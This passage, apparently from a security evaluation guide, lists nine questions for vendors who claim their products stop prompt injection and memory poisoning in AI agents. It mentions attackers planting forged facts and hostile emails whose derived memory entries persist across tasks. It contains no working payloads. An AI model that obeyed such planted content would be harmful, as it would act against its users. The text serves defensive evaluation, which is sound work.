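Chang and colleagues ask developers of defences to state which attacks they tested, which ones they expect the defence to stop and which are out of scope. A reviewer can ask the same questions of any vendor that claims to prevent prompt injection or memory poisoning.

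1. Which parts of the context could the attacker change, and did the tests include false facts and forged data as well as instructions?
2. What was the success rate without the product? A fall to zero means little if a current model already resisted nearly all the attacks.
3. Does the reported rate count payloads written to memory, payloads retrieved or harmful actions in later tasks?
4. How many ordinary tasks did the agent complete with the product on, and did those tasks depend on outside text such as bills and emails?
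5. How many false alarms would the product raise each week on the company's own mail?
6. Did anyone who knew how the product works try to defeat it?
7. Does the record of a text's source survive a summary, storage in memory and a message to another agent?
8. If the vendor offers a guarantee, what does it assume about the number of planted entries, the judge, the keys and the policies that the customer has to write?
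9. Starting from one hostile email, can the product find and remove every memory entry that the agent derived from it?
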